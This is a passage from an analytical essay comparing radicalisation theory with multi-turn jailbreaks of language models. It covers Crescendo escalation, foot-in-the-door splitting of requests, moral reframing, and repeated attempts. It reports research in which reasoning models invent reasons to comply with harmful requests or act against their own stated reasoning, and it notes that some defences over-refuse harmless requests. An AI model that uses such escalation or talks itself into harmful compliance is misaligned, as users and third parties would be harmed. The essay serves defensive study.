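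The effect of a conversation still ends when the context is deleted, because $\delta$ is then zero and so is $\Delta W$. The computer never calculates $\Delta W$ or writes it into the weights, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. They also show that reading a context token by token can be written as a series of gradient descent steps, the procedure that ordinary training uses, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. Many-shot prompting can therefore be described as implicit fine-tuning even though its effect ends when the examples are removed.

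Someone could deliberately make the change permanent by altering the model's weights. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed weight change to as many as 100 sample tokens, and in a one-layer model it came close to reproducing the context's effect on new tokens as well. Saving such a change in a chatbot would make the context's effect last.

The table sets these routes beside the ordinary case, in which the conversation's own text is all there is.

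| Route | What is stored | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | The messages and replies | As long as the service keeps sending them to the model | Deleting them or starting a new conversation |
| Memory and notes | Short entries, and any later entries that grew out of them | Until someone deletes them, though they act only when retrieved | Deleting the original entry and its descendants |
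| Summary of a long context | Selected facts, conclusions and instructions | Until a later summary drops them or the task ends | Correcting the summary or going back to the full text |
| Training on transcripts | New weights | In every conversation with that version of the model | Restoring the old weights; retraining may remove only part of the effect |
| Implicit change of weights | Nothing | For one token at a time, while the context is present | Deleting the context |

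## Do a model's options narrow, and does harm come to look justified?

People who climb Moghaddam's staircase see fewer ways out on each higher floor and come to believe that violence is right. They are a tiny share of those who started with them, and they begin with a grievance of their own. A model could resemble them in any of these ways even if no change lasts after the conversation ends.

### Radicalisation research on language models

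Nobody seems to have applied the staircase to a language model itself. Most research connecting radicalisation with language models is about the radicalisation of people. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, gave an early OpenAI model prompts adapted from right-wing extremist narratives to judge whether extremists could use it to spread their ideas and recruit. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) treats chatbots and companion apps as a new setting in which users may radicalise. Beşgül (2026), in *Early Detection of Lone-Wolf Radicalization*, uses Moghaddam's staircase, but as a guide to warning signs that a chatbot might detect in its users.

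The closest work is *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which had two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct talk to each other. One played a person whose traits came from a respondent to an American social survey, and the other tried to make that character's views more extreme over 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war. They kept these questions and answers out of the conversation so that answering could not commit the character to a position.

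By the end, every measure was higher than in control conversations that discussed the same belief neutrally. The effect was larger for beliefs the character already considered important. It spread to related beliefs but hardly to unrelated ones. Two other open models gave similar results.

"Radicalisation" is too strong a word for this. One of the important beliefs was "Retirement enhances quality of life", and the unimportant ones included a preference for mountains over beaches. A character that becomes more willing to go to war over retirement can hardly be said to have reached Moghaddam's third floor. The model was also playing a part, and sometimes it broke character and answered that it was a neutral AI without feelings or money. With important beliefs, most measures rose sharply in the first few turns and then levelled off or fell, which doesn't look much like climbing a staircase.

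Seckin and colleagues don't use Moghaddam's floors, so comparing the floors to the stages of an attack is an analogy without experimental support.

### The floors beside the stages of an attack

Ozmen and Majumdar describe a Crescendo dialogue as moving from background, through specific details, to the forbidden request. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) list eleven signs of manipulation to look for as a dialogue progresses. Some are social, such as building rapport or claiming authority. Others concern the dialogue's structure, such as splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, or its framing, such as presenting the request as fiction or as routine.

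| Floor | In the person | Nearest counterpart in an escalating dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | A sense that his group gets less than it deserves | None in the model; the attacker arrives with a goal |
| First | A search for a legitimate remedy, which fails | None in the model; the attacker may have asked directly and met a refusal |
| Second | Anger at a substitute target | None; an attacker may approach through a harmless related subject, but his goal stays the same |
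| Third | A morality in which the cause justifies violence | Partial; a story, a research project or a professional role makes the request look acceptable |
| Fourth | Membership, a role and hardly any way out | Partial; the model may be playing a role, and its earlier answers are in the context |
| Fifth | An attack, after sidestepping inhibitions | The forbidden reply, once refusal has become unlikely |

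The lower three floors, where Moghaddam places the causes of terrorism, have counterparts only in the attacker, who wants something, can't get it by asking directly and looks for another way. If anyone climbs a staircase during a Crescendo attack, it is arguably the user, though he may be a safety researcher with no grievance.

### Do the options narrow?

A model's probabilities shift towards the forbidden reply as an attack proceeds. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked the logit of a sensitive word, the raw score that software converts into a probability, and reports that it rose as the prompt accumulated conditions related to the word. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) had an attacking model press three small reasoning models for dangerous technical knowledge over 15 turns. Once Qwen-4B-Thinking had given a harmful reply, it could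 get stuck repeating that reply for the rest of the dialogue.

But a shift in probability need not be a narrowing. Let $r$ be the probability that the model refuses, and suppose that it otherwise complies. The number of outcomes that are effectively open is

$$N = \exp\big(-r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)\big),$$

which is 1 when one outcome is certain and 2 when both are equally likely. If an attack lowers $r$ from 99% to 50% and then to 1%, $N$ goes from 1.06 to 2 and back to 1.06. These figures are invented, but they show that the model's options would widen before they narrowed, and that it would end with as many as it had at the start. A well-trained model facing a direct request is already as constrained as a recruit on the fourth floor, except that the only door open to it leads to a refusal.

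As people climb Moghaddam's staircase, they believe that fewer doors are open to them. A language model has no exact equivalent, because the first word of a refusal always keeps some probability. But software can remove unlikely tokens before choosing one. For at least two of their models, Kasu and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% or 95% of the probability, which could rule out a refusal in a given reply. A new message can still make refusal likely again, as happened when the user in the Crescendo experiment named the swear word.

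The two results on the other side are also weaker than they first appear. Text about a subject makes words related to that subject more likely even without an attack, and *Path Drift* used only three generations for each condition. The repetition in Qwen occurred while the attacker was still attacking and the earlier harmful replies were still in the context. Refusals can also persist. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a retrained model began refusing when a Crescendo dialogue turned towards harm, and kept refusing as the attacker continued.

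### Does the reasoning overlook the harm or argue for it?

Moghaddam's recruit knows that the attack will kill people and thinks it is right. A moral argument can also work on models. In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) took harmful requests that models had refused and used software to recast them as virtuous. Across five models, the new versions often succeeded on the first attempt, and more often with repeated attempts. If the moral argument made the difference, this resembles the third floor of the staircase fairly well. However, a request that describes a virtuous act also looks less like the requests that models learn to refuse, and we cannot tell from the replies alone which of the two mattered.

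Models that write out their reasoning offer better evidence. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to trick the models, to open models trained to reason about mathematics or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but afterwards they did so 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of those cases, the reasoning contained an argument for complying that the user had not supplied. For instance, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences.

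These models detected the harm. In over 85% of the cases with such an argument, the reasoning had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 95% of the time.

Yet most of the models' arguments differ from a recruit's. A recruit adopts a new morality in which killing is justified, whereas the models usually reasoned from new facts, such as that the user was a student or that the request was only for a story. If so, there would be little or no harm to justify. Some models argued that complying might do good, which is closer to the reasoning Moghaddam describes.

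The activations changed along with the text. In one of the models, s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach found a direction that tracked the model's estimate of how harmful the request was, and another that tracked its tendency to comply. After a sentence arguing for compliance, the harmfulness score fell by 2.9 on average and the compliance score rose by 3.1. When they made the model rewrite that sentence without such an argument, neither score moved by more than 0.2. Raising the harmfulness score again restored many of the refusals. The same remedy seems unlikely to work on a terrorist recruit, who already knows that people will die.

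Those were single requests, with no escalation. Kasu and colleagues studied long dialogues and judged the reasoning and the reply separately at every turn. The table gives the share of turns in each category when the model's instructions did not mention whether anyone was watching.

| Model | Both safe | Unsafe reasoning, safe reply | Safe reasoning, harmful reply | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
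| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.0% | 36.4% | 8.0% | 23.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini | 49.8% | 36.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen-4B-Thinking | 30.7% | 18.7% | 12.7% | 38.0% |

For each model, roughly three quarters of the harmful replies came with unsafe reasoning. In the rest, the judges rated the reasoning safe, and the model often wrote outright in it that it should refuse, but still gave a harmful reply.

The label "unsafe" does not distinguish reasoning that endorses a harmful goal from reasoning that plans how to carry it out, which a model could do without any sign of having noticed the harm. The figures are also rough because the judges were three small open models, there was only one kind of harmful request, and the 450 turns for each model came from 30 conversations, so they are not 450 independent observations.

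A model's reply can also contradict its reasoning when there is no harm to overlook or justify. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the user challenged a model's answers to factual questions eight times without offering any new evidence. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", the model reasoned its way to the correct option again but then gave a different answer. In this, the model is more like the people in McCauley and Moskalenko's account who join a violent group without holding its opinions than like anyone on Moghaddam's third floor. The comparison assumes that the written reasoning reveals what produced the answer, which is not always true.

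So the written reasoning before a harmful reply can contain arguments for the harm or objections to it, and it is unclear how often, under escalation, it doesn't mention the harm at all. The earlier probe readings suggest that a Crescendo dialogue makes the model represent a forbidden reply as less harmful, but that model doesn't reason before answering. An experimenter could settle the question by running Crescendo on a reasoning model and having people sort the reasoning before each harmful reply into three groups: no mention of harm, harm mentioned and defended, and harm mentioned with an objection.

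### Few climbers, many attempts

Few people reach the top of the staircase, and few attempts on a well-defended model succeed. In both cases, completing every step would be rare if each one failed fairly often. But an attack success rate measures the share of attempts that succeed, often on the same model, rather than a share of people as in the staircase.

Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist attacks, then tried an automated single-message attack on it. At least one attempt had worked on 11.7% of tasks after three attempts, 21.7% after five and 38.3% after ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the three-attempt result would imply a success rate of about 4% per attempt and 34% after ten, which is close to the measured rate. The attacker only had to keep trying the same model, whereas a terrorist organisation needs to find an unusual person.

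The comparison works better from a recruiter's point of view. Like an attacker, a recruiter can approach many people and may need only one to agree. But the people he approaches differ, and any of them may go to the police, whereas an attacker can try again with an identical copy of the model that just refused him.

For this reason, Miah and colleagues also measure a defence by what it costs the attacker:

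$$\hat{c} = \frac{\bar{b}}{\text{ASR}},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average effort per task and ASR the attack success rate. An attack that takes eight turns per task and works on one task in five costs 40 turns per success. Their defence multiplied the cost by between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack.

### Who supplies the direction?

Moghaddam's climbers are partly guided by others. Speakers on the second floor give them somebody to blame, and an organisation provides the morality and the role. Models are not entirely passive. Seckin and colleagues' characters moved further on beliefs they already held, and Yong and Bach's models came up with their own reasons for complying. Models also drifted from their usual persona in conversations where nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

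None of this amounts to a grievance. The characters' beliefs came from personas assigned by researchers, and the model's reasons for complying served someone else's request. The drift was not directed at a goal, and the user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well.

In a deliberate attack, the direction comes from outside the model at every step. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test for models that use tools, includes a foot-in-the-door attack in which software divides the forbidden request into smaller commitments, each chosen to bring the attacker's goal closer, and adjusts later messages to the model's answers. The attack has six steps by default, and whoever runs the test can change that number. Moghaddam's staircase also has six levels, but he was describing a process whose number of stages he could not set. A chatbot writes nothing more once its user stops typing, whereas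 a person can keep climbing the staircase when nobody is talking to them. The law graduate who has lost faith in his government, for example, may go home and become angrier.

### Prevention on the ground floor

Moghaddam advises governments to put prevention first. He argues that arresting or killing people who have reached the top of the staircase brings short-term gains at best, because others will follow them as long as conditions on the ground floor stay the same. He recommends fair procedures and forms of democracy suited to the local culture, so that people with a grievance have legitimate ways to address it.

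Suspending an attacker's account resembles removing one person from the top floor, since the model remains as easy to attack as before. Better training comes closer to Moghaddam's advice, because it affects every conversation before anyone has attacked. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, retraining lowered the rate of harmful replies under automated Crescendo from 52.5% to 15%. Yong and Bach made a model refuse more than 95% of the harmful requests in their tests by mixing as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety into the training data. About 37% of the model's safe answers still followed reasoning that argued for complying. The training made the model less likely to act on these arguments but did not remove them, much as most people who hear the case for violence do not become violent.

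Even so, training makes attacks harder without reducing the attacker's reasons to try, whereas Moghaddam wants to remove those reasons. A model that readily answers legitimate questions would be closer to his open doors. STAIR, one of the defences that Miah and colleagues tested, reduced average attack success from 74.9% to 31.4%, but it fully answered only 44% and 62% of the requests in two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such refusals plausibly give users a motive to look for a way round the model, but this is untested. Answering legitimate questions would also do nothing about users whose aims are harmful.

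**Judging the whole conversation** corresponds to noticing people while they are still climbing the staircase. Miah and colleagues' defence, TRACE, trains a model to review the dialogue before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation, scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intentions, and then answers, answers with caution or refuses. The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell to 14.5%, and the model still fully answered 93% of the harmless requests. Two attacks not used in its training succeeded about 20% of the time. A second small model trained the same way did about as well.

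During attacks, the trained model refused more as the conversation went on. It answered normally in 97% of first turns but refused in 76% of seventh turns. This narrowed the attacker's options, which is the opposite of what escalation is meant to do. The rise probably overstates the effect, because some of these attacks stop once they succeed, leaving a larger share of failing attacks by the seventh turn. It is also unclear how the model would treat a long, honest conversation about a sensitive subject, because the two sets of harmless requests contained only single messages.

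A service can **clear the context** between messages, which would remove whatever the earlier turns had contributed to the model's compliance. Nobody can return a recruit to the ground floor in this way, by deleting what he has heard. Clearing the context would also remove the evidence that a judge of the whole conversation depends on. TRACE found a sign of manipulation in only 4% of the first turns of attacks, compared with 85% of the seventh, so a patient attacker would benefit from being treated as new. A service could clear the dialogue and still track risk across the conversation by keeping its risk score in separate software, where the model would not read it and the attacker could not erase it.
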